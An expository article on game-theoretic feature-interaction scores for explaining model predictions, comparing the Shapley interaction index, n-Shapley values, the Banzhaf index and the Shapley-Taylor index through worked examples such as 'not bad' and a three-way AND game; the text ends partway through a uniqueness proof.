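# The Shapley-Taylor interaction index and Faith-Shap: scoring feature interactions, and why counting every subset fails for images

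## How a prediction becomes a game between features

The Shapley-Taylor interaction index and Faith-Shap are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each assigns a number to every input feature (such as a word, a table column or an image patch) and to every pair or larger group of features up to a chosen size. Together, these numbers account for the model's output. Both methods are based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Machine-learning researchers later used it to divide a prediction among features.

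The Shapley value scores features one at a time, but many predictions depend on combinations of features. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extended it to groups of features by analogy with a Taylor series. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *FAITH-SHAP*, instead looked for the scores that best reproduce the model's output across all subsets of the features. The two indices often give different scores to the same pair of features. In general, computing either index exactly requires the model's output on every subset, which is feasible for a short sentence but not for an image with hundreds of patches.

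### The value function

A cooperative game has a set of players and a rule that gives every subset of them a number. Building one from a prediction requires a trained model, one input, and a way to run the model with part of the input missing. The players are the input's features. Let N be the set of all d features. A mask is a choice of which features to keep and which to remove, so there are 2^d masks. The kept features form a subset S, which game theorists call a coalition. The value function v gives the model's output v(S) when only the features in S are kept. So v(∅) is the output with every feature removed, and v(N) is the output on the intact input.

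The film review "Her acting never fails to impress" has six words, so d = 6 and there are 64 masks. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, ran it through a version of the language model BERT that judges the sentiment of reviews. The whole sentence scored +0.98 and the sentence with "never" masked scored −0.96, which gives two of the 64 values of v.

Researchers make a word absent in different ways. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces the word with a placeholder token, Tsai and colleagues delete it, and Dhamdhere and colleagues replace its usual numerical code with zeros. When a model writes text instead of choosing between classes, v must still be a single number, so *SPEX* uses a measure of how likely the model is to produce its original answer when part of the prompt is missing.

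For an image, patches take the place of words. The vision transformers in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) divide a 224 by 224 pixel picture into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide, and a mask determines which patches the model receives. A fixed value, such as the average pixel, can replace the missing patches, or a transformer can block attention to them, as *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) describes. The output is the score of one class, and that class stays the same for every mask. If the full picture shows a cat, v(S) is the cat score even when the model would classify the masked picture as a dog. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) uses the logit, a raw score that can be negative and that the model later converts into a probability. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) uses the probability itself,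 so v lies between 0 and 1.

### The Shapley value

Starting from the empty mask, we restore the features one at a time in some order and credit each feature with the change in output when it is restored. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all d! possible orderings.

Many orderings put the same features ahead of feature i, so the average also has a form that runs over subsets:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ i) − v(S) ], over all subsets S that leave out i.

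Here |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways before i, and the remaining features in (d − |S| − 1)! ways after it. Every context size, from no other features to all d − 1 of them, has the same total weight of 1/d. For d = 196, the single empty context therefore counts as much as all the contexts with 98 patches combined, although there are vastly more of those.

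The Shapley value is the only scoring rule that satisfies all four of the following axioms. Linearity means that if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two, and that doubling v doubles every score. Symmetry gives the same score to two features that have the same effect in every context. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to a feature that never changes the output. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the change in output from the empty input to the full one. Shapley's original list had three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, because one of them covered both dummy and efficiency. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a wider dummy axiom that also applies to a feature that adds the same amount in every context. Such a feature gets exactly that amount, and any group that contains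 it gets zero.

The axioms constrain how scores are computed from v, but they don't determine how to choose v. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows with a small example how much this choice can change the scores. A model multiplies two numbers, and the input is (1, 1). If removing a feature sets it to 0, the output is 0 unless both features are present, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. If the reference point is instead (1, 0), the first feature is 1 whether it is present or not, so the second feature gets a value of 1 and the first gets 0, even though the model and the prediction are the same. Other definitions of v average the output over many reference inputs, or over inputs that are likely given the remaining features. These two definitions agree in general only when the features are statistically independent.

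### What a single score hides

In a made-up example, a sentiment model scores the phrase "not bad", and v is 0 for the empty text, −0.2 for "not" alone, −0.8 for "bad" alone and +0.6 for the two together. If "not" is added first, it contributes −0.2 and "bad" then contributes 0.8. If "bad" is added first, it contributes −0.8 and "not" then contributes 1.4. Averaged over the two orders, "not" contributes 0.6 and "bad" contributes 0.

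These Shapley values are correct, and they add up to 0.6 as they should. But they would be exactly the same for a model that doesn't account for negation, in which "not" always adds 0.6 and "bad" has no effect.

A starker example is the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, each feature's Shapley value is 0, the same as for a model that ignores its input. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) uses this function to show that Integrated Gradients, which also scores features individually, has the same limitation.

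They also compared two trained models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network they had trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6%. They computed pairwise scores from each network's second derivatives, and these suggested a reason for the difference. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive joint effect, while the convolutional network had mostly negative joint effects, for pairs such as "movie" and "bad". This is only one sentence, and their method is neither Shapley-Taylor nor Faith-Shap, but it gives the kind of diagnosis that people want from interaction scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues go further and use negation as a test. They say a network needs fixing if it shows no interaction between "not" and the word it modifies.

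### Discrete derivatives

To measure a joint effect, compare what two features do together with what each does alone. For features i and j and a context T that contains neither of them, the discrete derivative is

δ_ij v(T) = v(T ∪ ij) − v(T ∪ i) − v(T ∪ j) + v(T).

Rearranging the terms shows that this is the contribution of j when i is present minus the contribution of j when i is absent. It is zero if the two features do not interact in that context. For "not bad" in the empty context it is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.6, and for exclusive-or it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, so it detects both interactions, which the Shapley values did not show.

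A positive derivative means that a pair's effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects, but the pair can still lower the prediction. Tsai and colleagues used Faith-Shap to explain a BERT model's predictions about film reviews. When pairs are the largest groups scored, Faith-Shap's pair scores are averages of these derivatives. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored +0.818, a clear case of negation. In "I got a headache instead", the pair "headache" and "instead" scored +0.396, although the review is hostile. Each word counts against the film, but together they count against it less than their separate scores would suggest.

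For larger groups the definition repeats itself. The derivative for three features is the change in a pair's derivative when the third feature arrives, and so on upwards. Written out for any group S and any context T outside it, the result is

δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L), over all subsets L of S.

Adding a single feature i to a context T contributes v(T ∪ i) − v(T). For each context, measuring an interaction takes four model outputs for a pair, eight for a triple, and 2^s for a group of size s.

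A feature's effect on a prediction can depend on which other features are present. Nagarajan and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures of cats, dogs and birds after adding a red marker to every dog and some of the cats, so that the marker became a cue for "dog". They call a feature a contextual distractor if adding it to an otherwise complete image lowers the target class's score, as the marker may do for a cat. In both this dataset and natural photographs from Salient ImageNet, the average contribution of such features fell almost linearly as more of the image became visible. Such a feature can raise the score when little else is visible and lower it in the full image. If single patches do this, there is no reason to expect the derivative of a pair to stay the same across contexts, so any rule that gives the pair one number has to use a single context or average over many.

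### Möbius coefficients and unanimity games

One context is special because it contains nothing else. The discrete derivative of a group S at the empty mask is the group's Möbius coefficient:

a(S) = δ_S v(∅) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), over all subsets T of S.

With two features there are four coefficients, which *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) writes out: v(∅) for the empty group, v(1) − v(∅) and v(2) − v(∅) for the single features, and the pair's discrete derivative. For "not bad" these are 0, −0.2, −0.8 and 1.6. They add up to 0.6, the output on the whole phrase, and this is no accident. For every mask S,

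v(S) = Σ a(T), over all subsets T of S.

To prove this, we replace each a(T) with its definition and collect the terms that contain v(U) for a fixed subset U of S. There is one such term for each T between U and S, with alternating signs. If U is smaller than S, half the terms are positive and half are negative, so they cancel, leaving only v(S). *shapiq* (2024), the paper on the software library of that name, notes that the coefficients are also the only numbers with this property. Game theorists call them Harsanyi dividends.

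In their 2024 paper, Kang and colleagues computed the Möbius coefficients of a real model for the sentence about the actress. They found strongly negative coefficients for "never" and for "fails", and a large positive one for the pair. All the coefficients add up to +0.98. Masking "never" removes every coefficient whose group contains that word, including the positive one for the pair, and the rest add up to −0.96.

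There is another way to put the same fact, and most proofs about interaction indices rely on it. A unanimity game is the simplest possible joint effect. Choose a group R, and let u_R(S) be 1 if all of R is present in S and 0 if any member is missing. The formula for v(S) then reads

v = Σ a(R) u_R, over all groups R.

Every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games, with the Möbius coefficients as weights. So an index that satisfies linearity is completely determined by its values on unanimity games.

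The Shapley value illustrates this well. In the game u_R, features outside R never change anything, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. The members of R are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and by efficiency those scores add up to 1. Each member therefore gets 1/|R|. Linearity carries this over to any v:

φᵢ = Σ a(S) / |S|, over all groups S that contain i.

This proves that no other rule can satisfy the four axioms. It also shows that the Shapley value splits every joint effect equally among the features involved. In "not bad", each word's score is its own effect plus half of the pair's coefficient of 1.6. So "not" scores −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, and "bad" scores −0.8 + 0.8 = 0 because its own effect cancels its half of the joint effect.

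Discrete derivatives in other contexts are sums of Möbius coefficients too. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) expresses one feature's contribution in context T as the sum of a(L ∪ i) over all subsets L of T. For a group S, the derivative is the sum of a(L ∪ S) over the same subsets. As the context grows, more of the larger groups that contain S become complete, and their coefficients are added to the sum. Derivatives depend on context only because of these added coefficients. If no group larger than a pair has a nonzero coefficient, each pair's derivative is the same in every context.

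### The multilinear extension

A mask makes each feature either present or absent. The game theorist Guillermo Owen, in 1972, extended the value function to everything in between. Keep each feature i with probability xᵢ, independently of the others, and let g(x₁, …, x_d) be the expected output:

g(x) = Σ v(S) × (product of xᵢ for i in S) × (product of 1 − xᵢ for i not in S), over all subsets S.

If every xᵢ is 0 or 1, chance plays no part and g is simply v. Otherwise g is a weighted average of the outputs on all masks. In Möbius coefficients it becomes shorter, as *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) sets out:

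g(x) = Σ a(S) × (product of xᵢ for i in S), over all subsets S.

If each feature is kept independently with its own probability, g gives the expected prediction. A coefficient counts only when its whole group of features is present, and the probability of that is the product of the features' probabilities. For "not bad", g = −0.2x − 0.8y + 1.6xy, where x and y are the probabilities of keeping "not" and "bad". Setting both to one half gives −0.1, which is the average of the predictions for neither word (0), "not" alone (−0.2), "bad" alone (−0.8) and both words (0.6).

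g is useful because it has ordinary derivatives. Differentiating it once with respect to each feature in S and evaluating the result at the corner that represents the mask T gives the discrete derivative δ_S v(T). At the origin, where every probability is 0, this is the Möbius coefficient a(S). Owen showed that the Shapley value of feature i is the integral of g's derivative with respect to xᵢ as all the probabilities rise from 0 to 1 at a common value t. A group S that contains i contributes a(S) t^(|S| − 1) to this derivative, and the integral of t^(|S| − 1) from 0 to 1 is 1/|S|, so i again receives an equal share of a(S).

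### The three-way AND game

A small game with three features is enough to show most of the differences between interaction indices. In this game, v is 1 if all three features are present and 0 for the other seven masks, like a crude filter that flags a message only when it contains three particular words. This is the unanimity game for the group {1, 2, 3}. That group has a Möbius coefficient of 1, every other coefficient is 0, and the multilinear extension is x₁x₂x₃.

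For the product x₁x₂x₃, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. In any ordering, only the last feature added raises the output from 0 to 1, and each feature comes last in two of the six orderings. The subset formula gives the same value. Adding feature 1 changes the output only when the subset is {2, 3}, which has weight 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3. The integral also gives 1/3, because the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂x₃, which equals t² on the diagonal and integrates to 1/3 from t = 0 to 1.

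The discrete derivatives, up to relabelling the features, are these:

| Group | Context | Discrete derivative |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | empty, {2} or {3} | 0 |
| {1} | {2, 3} | 1 |
| {1, 2} | empty | 0 |
| {1, 2} | {3} | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | empty | 1 |

For the pair {1, 2} in the context {3}, the interaction is v(123) − v(13) − v(23) + v(3) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For the triple, seven of the eight terms are zero and only v(123) remains. An explanation that stops at pairs cannot include the triple's coefficient. It can score each pair using only two contexts. The pair does not interact when the third feature is absent, but when that feature is present, the interaction equals the model's entire output.

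## The older answer: the Shapley interaction index

### Why the four axioms no longer suffice

To score the pair {1, 2} in the AND game with a single number, we have to choose how to weight the pair's two contexts. For single features, the four Shapley axioms determine the weights. These axioms extend naturally to groups. Linearity and symmetry stay the same, the dummy axiom gives zero to every group that contains a feature with no effect, and efficiency requires the scores of all groups up to size k to add up to v(N) − v(∅).

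When k is 2 or more, many rules satisfy all four axioms. One of them gives every feature its Shapley value and every pair a score of zero, which makes it useless for measuring interaction. In the AND game, symmetry gives the three single features the same score q and the three pairs the same score p, and efficiency requires 3q + 3p = 1. The solutions include q = 1/3 with p = 0, q = 0 with p = 1/3, and q = −1/6 with p = 1/2. When only single features receive scores, the equation is 3q = 1, so q must be 1/3.

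The same freedom exists in every unanimity game with two or more members. Because an index is linear, any set of choices for these games determines its values for all value functions. Every proposal therefore has to add a requirement to settle these choices, and much of the debate over the indices is about which requirement is reasonable.

### Owen's index for pairs

The first index for pairs came from the paper that introduced the multilinear extension, Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*. Owen's score for a pair is an average of its discrete derivatives:

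I(ij) = Σ [ |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × δ_ij v(T), over all contexts T that contain neither i nor j.

As with the Shapley value, every context size has the same total weight, here 1/(d − 1). *Technical Note* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this to split a pair's score by context size. For each m from 0 to d − 2, they average the derivative over all contexts with exactly m features, and the mean of those averages is Owen's index. Their example is a picture of a face, with the eyes as the two features. The derivatives measure how the eyes interact when little else is visible if m is small, and within a nearly complete face if m is large. In the AND game, the average is 0 for m = 0 and 1 for m = 1, so each pair scores 1/2.

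The index attracted little notice. Toshiaki Murofushi and S. Soneda rediscovered it about twenty years later, according to *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* by Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal. Michel Grabisch then extended it from pairs to groups of any size.

### The recursive axiom

Grabisch and Roubens (1999) gave the axioms for the extended index in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*. They wanted to measure the cooperation between players that the Shapley value does not show.

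Their additional requirement, the recursive axiom, defines the interaction between i and j as the Shapley value of i in a game where j is always present, minus its Shapley value in a game where j is always absent. Swapping i and j gives the same result. In the AND game, if feature 2 is always present, features 1 and 3 form a two-way AND, and feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2. If feature 2 is always absent, the output is always 0, so feature 1's Shapley value is 0. The pair {1, 2} therefore scores 1/2, as it does under Owen's formula.

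The axiom applies the same step to a larger group S. For any member j, the score of S equals the score of the rest of the group with j always present, minus the score of the rest with j absent. Pair scores therefore follow from single-feature scores, triple scores from pair scores, and so on. Since the four original axioms fix the single-feature scores, every other score is fixed too.

Grabisch and Roubens also gave a second version of the axiom and proved that the two are equivalent for any index that satisfies linearity, dummy and symmetry. For a pair, the second version merges i and j into one player. The interaction is that player's Shapley value minus the sum of i's Shapley value when j is absent and j's Shapley value when i is absent. When there are only two features, as in "not bad", the interaction equals the pair's discrete derivative, 1.6.

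### The formula and the fused player

The only index that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and the recursive axiom, and that gives single features their Shapley values, is the Shapley interaction index:

I(S) = Σ [ |T|! (d − |T| − |S|)! / (d − |S| + 1)! ] × δ_S v(T), over all contexts T outside S.

Dhamdhere and colleagues note that the weights come from a random ordering. Suppose we merge the members of S into one player and put the resulting d − |S| + 1 players in random order. The weight of T is the probability that the players ahead of the merged player are exactly the members of T. The group's score is thus the expected value of its discrete derivative, evaluated at the set of players ahead of it.

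This also gives a quick way to find the index from the Möbius coefficients. Take the unanimity game for a group R and let S be part of R. The derivative of S is 1 if all the other members of R are already present and 0 otherwise. So the fused player has to come after each of the |R| − |S| remaining members, and the probability of that is 1/(|R| − |S| + 1). By linearity, for any v,

I(S) = Σ a(R) / (|R| − |S| + 1), over all groups R that contain S.

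The AND game has one nonzero coefficient, a(123) = 1. Each single feature scores 1/3, each pair 1/2 and the triple 1. The three single features and three pairs total 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/2 = 2.5, although the model's output on the full input is 1.

### What speaks for the index

A pair's score does not depend on k, so someone who has scored pairs can go on to score triples and keep all the earlier scores. The single scores remain ordinary Shapley values, so the index adds to an existing Shapley explanation without changing it. Each score can also be interpreted on its own. A pair's score, for example, measures how much one feature's presence changes the value of the other.

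Tsai and colleagues consider it a defect that the scores don't depend on k. They argue that an explanation limited to pairs should be the best one possible using pairs, which is impossible if the scores don't depend on that limit. They also find the recursive axiom less natural than the original four, because it mainly serves to make the index unique. Fujimoto and colleagues, who work in the same tradition as Grabisch and Roubens, likewise call the axiom "tailor-made".

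An axiom of this kind is still needed even if single features must receive their Shapley values. Marichal and Roubens's chaining interaction index (*The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*) also satisfies linearity, dummy and symmetry and gives single features their Shapley values, but it scores each pair in the AND game at 2/3 instead of 1/2.

Fujimoto and colleagues replaced the recursive axiom with one that is easier to defend. If the members of a group have no effect on the output until all of them are present, the group behaves like a single player, so its interaction score should equal the value of the player formed by merging them. They proved that, given linearity, symmetry and a dummy axiom extended to such groups, this requirement is equivalent to the recursive axiom. Their result answers the complaint that the recursive axiom is merely technical, but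 it does not change the index or its total of 2.5.

### The efficiency objection

The single scores are Shapley values, which already add up to v(N) − v(∅), so efficiency holds only if the scores of all larger groups sum to zero. In general they don't, and the AND game is one example. For "not bad", the Shapley values are 0.6 and 0 and the pair's score is 1.6, which gives a total of 2.2, while the model's output is 0.6.

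Dhamdhere and colleagues, and later Tsai and colleagues, consider this the index's most serious fault. Scores that don't add up to the prediction can't be shares of it, and a reader has no fixed total for judging whether a pair's score is large. Dhamdhere and colleagues also use two examples, a model with a cross term and a majority vote, to argue that the index can exaggerate interactions or give them what seems to be the wrong sign.

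Grabisch and Roubens used pair scores to describe how the single scores depend on one another, not as shares of a total. In their framework, efficiency is a property of the single scores. Adding the pair scores to them counts the same effect more than once, because each Shapley value in "not bad" already includes half of the joint effect of 1.6. This answers the objection for someone who only wants to know which features interact. But most machine-learning explanations present their scores as a division of the prediction into single and joint effects, and the objection still applies to them.

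### n-Shapley values

The double counting can be undone with a correction to the smaller groups. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, call the corrected scores n-Shapley values, where n is the order of explanation, written here as k. Groups of size k keep their Shapley interaction scores. For k = 2, each single feature gives up half of the score of every pair it belongs to:

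corrected score of i = φᵢ − ½ Σ I(ij), over all other features j.

The total now includes each pair's score once, but the correction also subtracts half that score from each of the pair's two features. The pair scores therefore cancel, leaving the sum of the Shapley values. Scott Lundberg and colleagues had already used this version for pairs. In the AND game, each feature belongs to two pairs that score 1/2 each, so its corrected score is 1/3 − ½ × (1/2 + 1/2) = −1/6. The pairs still score 1/2 each, so the total is 3 × (−1/6) + 3 × 1/2 = 1.

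For larger k the correction uses the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that starts with B₀ = 1, B₁ = −1/2 and B₂ = 1/6:

corrected score of S = Σ B_|K| × I(S ∪ K), over all groups K outside S with at most k − |S| members.

The numbers are the ones that make the total come out right at every order. According to *SHAP-IQ* (2023), this is the only recursive way of combining the Shapley interaction scores that restores efficiency. For the AND game it gives the following scores:

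| k | Each single feature | Each pair | The triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | no score | no score | 1 |
| 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | no score | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At k = d the scores are the Möbius coefficients, as the last row shows. They also equal the Möbius coefficients at a smaller k if every group larger than k has a coefficient of zero. In "not bad", for instance, the corrected scores at k = 2 are −0.2, −0.8 and 1.6.

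Efficiency requires giving up the older index's two advantages. The single scores are no longer Shapley values, and a pair's score can change when k grows, here from 1/2 to 0. The single score of −1/6 is also hard to interpret on its own, because adding a feature never lowers the output of the AND game. It is negative because it offsets the pairs' scores. Bordt and von Luxburg's charts reduce this problem by splitting each pair's score equally between its two features and stacking each half on that feature's single score. Each feature's bar in the AND game then consists of −1/6, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to its Shapley value of 1/3.

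How much the scores change with k depends on the model. Bordt and von Luxburg decomposed several kinds of classifier on four small tabular datasets and measured the average size of the interacting groups, giving larger effects more weight. Additive models have no interactions by design. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples, tended to be less accurate than the additive models and had interactions among many features. If an explanation of such a classifier stops at pairs, it has to assign a great deal of higher-order effect to groups that did not produce it.

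### The Banzhaf interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens derived a second index from the same recursive axiom by starting from a different score for single features. The Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power, is a feature's average effect over all contexts, with every context weighted equally. The corresponding index for groups is

B(S) = (1 / 2^(d − |S|)) × Σ δ_S v(T), over all contexts T outside S.

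The Banzhaf interaction index is the expected derivative when each feature outside S is independently present with probability 1/2. It equals the derivative of the multilinear extension g with respect to the features in S at the centre of the cube, where every probability is 1/2. The Shapley interaction index averages the same derivative of g along the diagonal from the empty mask to the full one.

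In the AND game, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices agree on pairs, because a pair has only two contexts and both indices weight them equally. Each pair has a Banzhaf score of 1/2 and each single feature has 1/4, so the three pairs and three single features total 2.25. The indices diverge as the AND includes more features; in a ten-way AND, a pair scores 1/9 under the Shapley interaction index and 1/256 under the Banzhaf interaction index.

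In an image with 196 patches, each pair leaves 194 others, and almost all subsets of those contain about half of them. The Banzhaf interaction index therefore puts about 96% of its weight on contexts with 83 to 111 other patches. The Shapley interaction index weights every context size equally, so it puts only 15% there. As a result, the Banzhaf score reflects very little of how two patches interact in a nearly complete picture.

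The Banzhaf interaction index does not satisfy efficiency, even for single features. It satisfies 2-efficiency instead, which means that if two features merge into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of their separate scores. In the AND game, merging features 1 and 2 leaves a two-way AND. The merged feature has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, which is the sum of the separate values, 1/4 + 1/4. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the separate Shapley values add up to 2/3.

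Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, argue that this property matters more for explanations than efficiency does. They want the influence of "is" and "n't" to add up to that of "isn't", because one text parser may split the word and another may not. They also point out that the Banzhaf interaction scores for groups of size k are exactly the coefficients for those groups in a fitted polynomial. The polynomial includes joint effects of at most k features and minimizes squared error over all masks, with each mask counting equally.

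## The Shapley-Taylor index: a truncated series with a remainder

The n-Shapley values restore efficiency by correcting scores that lack it. Three years earlier, Dhamdhere and colleagues had instead required efficiency directly, as an axiom replacing the recursive one, and kept linearity, dummy and symmetry. *A New Interaction Index inspired by the Taylor Series* (Agarwal, 2019) presented the resulting index as a way to study players in cooperative games. The 2020 paper applied it to the features of a model's input.

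### How the index scores a group

The scores depend on the order of explanation k, so we choose k first. The score of a group S with fewer than k members is its discrete derivative at the empty mask, δ_S v(∅), which equals its Möbius coefficient a(S). If k = 2, for example, a single feature's score is v(i) − v(∅), the change in output when we restore that feature to an otherwise empty input, regardless of its effect in other contexts.

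To score a group S with exactly k members, we start from the empty mask and restore the features one at a time in random order, as with the Shapley value. Just before the first member of S is restored, we compute the derivative δ_S v(T), where T is the set of features already present. The score of S is the average of this derivative over all d! orderings. Groups with more than k members get no score.

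Suppose five features arrive in the order 4, 2, 5, 1, 3. For the pair {1, 2}, the context is {4}, because only feature 4 arrives before both. Feature 5 arrives before feature 1 but after feature 2, so it isn't part of the context.

The Shapley interaction index also comes from random orderings, but it first merges the members of the group into one player. The merged player is equally likely to appear anywhere in the ordering, while the earlier of two separate features tends to appear early. The Shapley-Taylor index therefore measures pairs in smaller contexts. In an image with 196 patches, the average context for a pair contains about 65 other patches, compared with 97 for the Shapley interaction index.

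### The closed form

To turn the average over orderings into a sum over contexts, we need the probability that the features ahead of S are exactly the members of T. The members of T have to come first, in any of |T|! orders. A member of S has to come next, which leaves k choices, and the remaining d − |T| − 1 features can follow in any order. The probability is |T|! × k × (d − |T| − 1)! / d!, so the score of a group of size k is

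ST(S) = (k/d) × Σ δ_S v(T) / C(d − 1, |T|), over all contexts T outside S,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Dhamdhere and colleagues derive the same formula by a longer route, through Möbius coefficients and an integral.

For pairs at k = 2, the contexts with m features have a combined weight of 2(d − 1 − m) / (d(d − 1)), which decreases linearly as m grows. With 196 patches, contexts that contain at least 175 of the other 194 patches get about 1% of the weight, compared with about 10% under the Shapley interaction index. Zhang and colleagues derived the same weights another way, by splitting a model's output into the effect of each feature on its own and the effects of pairs, sorted by context size. In that sum, each pair's average effect in contexts of m features is multiplied by this weight.

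### The AND game in six orderings

In the three-way AND game with k = 2, each single feature scores v(i) − v(∅) = 0. A pair's discrete derivative is 0 in the empty context and 1 when the third feature is present. So a pair gets credit only in orderings where the third feature comes before both of its members:

| Ordering | Pair with a derivative of 1 | Its context |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | {2, 3} | {1} |
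| 1, 3, 2 | {2, 3} | {1} |
| 2, 1, 3 | {1, 3} | {2} |
| 2, 3, 1 | {1, 3} | {2} |
| 3, 1, 2 | {1, 2} | {3} |
| 3, 2, 1 | {1, 2} | {3} |

In every ordering, the pair of features that arrives last is credited with the full output. The other two pairs both contain the feature that arrives first, so their context is empty and their derivative is 0. Each pair comes last in two of the six orderings, so it scores 1/3. The closed form gives the same result, 2/3 × (0/1 + 1/2) = 1/3. The three scores add up to 1, which is the model's output, whereas under the Shapley interaction index they add up to 1.5.

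### Larger unanimity games

The same argument works for a unanimity game on any group R of r features, where r is at least k. A group S of k features inside R has a derivative of 1 if the other r − k members of R all arrive before any member of S, and 0 otherwise. In any ordering, the only group that meets this condition is the last k members of R to arrive. R contains C(r, k) groups of size k, all equally likely to arrive last, so each scores 1/C(r, k).

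If r is smaller than k, then R itself scores 1 and every other group scores 0. Since every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games, the index for any v is

ST(S) = a(S), if S has fewer than k members,

ST(S) = Σ a(R) / C(|R|, k), over all groups R that contain S, if S has exactly k members.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) tabulates these shares, along with those of other indices, for groups of up to 20 features. Some of its values for a pair inside a larger group R are these:

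| Features in R | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/19 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/10 | 1/45 | 1/190 |

A group of 20 features contains 190 pairs. Their Shapley-Taylor scores add up to 1, and their Shapley interaction scores add up to 10.

Raising k moves the credit to larger groups. In a four-way AND, each single feature scores 1/4 at k = 1, each pair scores 1/6 at k = 2, each triple scores 1/4 at k = 3, and the whole group scores 1 at k = 4. At each order, all smaller groups score 0. *Distributing Synergy Functions* calls an index that behaves this way "top-distributing". A practical benefit is that a group's score stops changing once k exceeds the group's size. Raising k from 2 to 3 changes the scores of pairs but not of single features, and raising it to 4 changes neither.

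At k = 2, a feature's Shapley value is its single score plus half the score of every pair it belongs to. This holds because a feature in a group of r features belongs to r − 1 of the group's pairs. Each pair has a share of 2/(r(r − 1)), and half of that, taken r − 1 times, is 1/r, the feature's share under the Shapley value. In the AND game, this gives 0 + ½ × (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/3. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Colon Cancer Using SHAP* (2022) uses the identity in reverse to calculate the single scores.

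### The interaction distribution axiom

Linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency do not determine this index on their own, because at k = 2 they leave open how to divide a joint effect between single features and pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues add the interaction distribution axiom, which gives single features none of the joint effect. The axiom applies to interaction functions, where the interaction function for a group T is the unanimity game for T multiplied by a constant c. In this function, every proper subset S of T with fewer than k members must get a score of 0.

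This axiom combines two requirements, which *Distributing Synergy Functions* separates. The weaker one assigns a joint effect of at most k features entirely to the group that produces it. Few people would object to this, and the n-Shapley values satisfy it too. The stronger one assigns effects of more than k features, which have no score of their own, only to groups of size k. The n-Shapley values violate this requirement in the AND game, where they give each single feature a score of −1/6 at k = 2.

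Dhamdhere and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that it keeps the effects of larger groups out of the scores of smaller ones. The score of a group with fewer than k members measures only that group's effect at the empty mask. They acknowledge that a score at size k mixes the group's own effect with its share of larger ones. They call this "reductive", and point out that the Shapley value is reductive too, because it puts every interaction into the scores of single features. A larger k reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer. Tsai and colleagues object that the rule leaves the smaller groups with impoverished scores.

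Another reasonable way to divide the credit is to apply the Shapley value twice, first to the model's output and then to each feature's Shapley value, treated as a value function of its own. According to *Distributing Synergy Functions*, this gives each single feature 1/r² and each pair 2/r² in a unanimity game on r features. In the three-way AND, each of the three features gets 1/9 and each of the three pairs gets 2/9, which adds up to 1. A clear weakness of the method is that in a two-way AND it gives each feature 1/4 and the pair only 1/2, even though neither feature does anything alone. *Distributing Synergy Functions* fixes this by giving groups of up to k features their Möbius coefficients and using the double Shapley value only for larger effects. The fixed version still gives 1/9 and 2/9 in the three-way AND.

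Dhamdhere and colleagues mention the double Shapley value but leave open which axiom would uniquely determine it. This alternative makes it harder to treat their own axiom as self-evident. Their axiom specifies the scores for unanimity games almost directly, so someone who would rather spread a triple's effect over both singles and pairs has little reason to accept it. The axiom is attractive mainly because it gives the smaller groups' scores a simple meaning.

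### Why only one index satisfies all five axioms

The uniqueness proof only has to cover unanimity games, because linearity extends the result to every other value function. It starts with the unanimity game for a group R with r members and any index that satisfies the five axioms.

Features outside R never change the output, so by the dummy axiom every group that contains one of them scores 0. The interaction distribution axiom also gives a score of 0 to every proper subset of R with fewer than k members.

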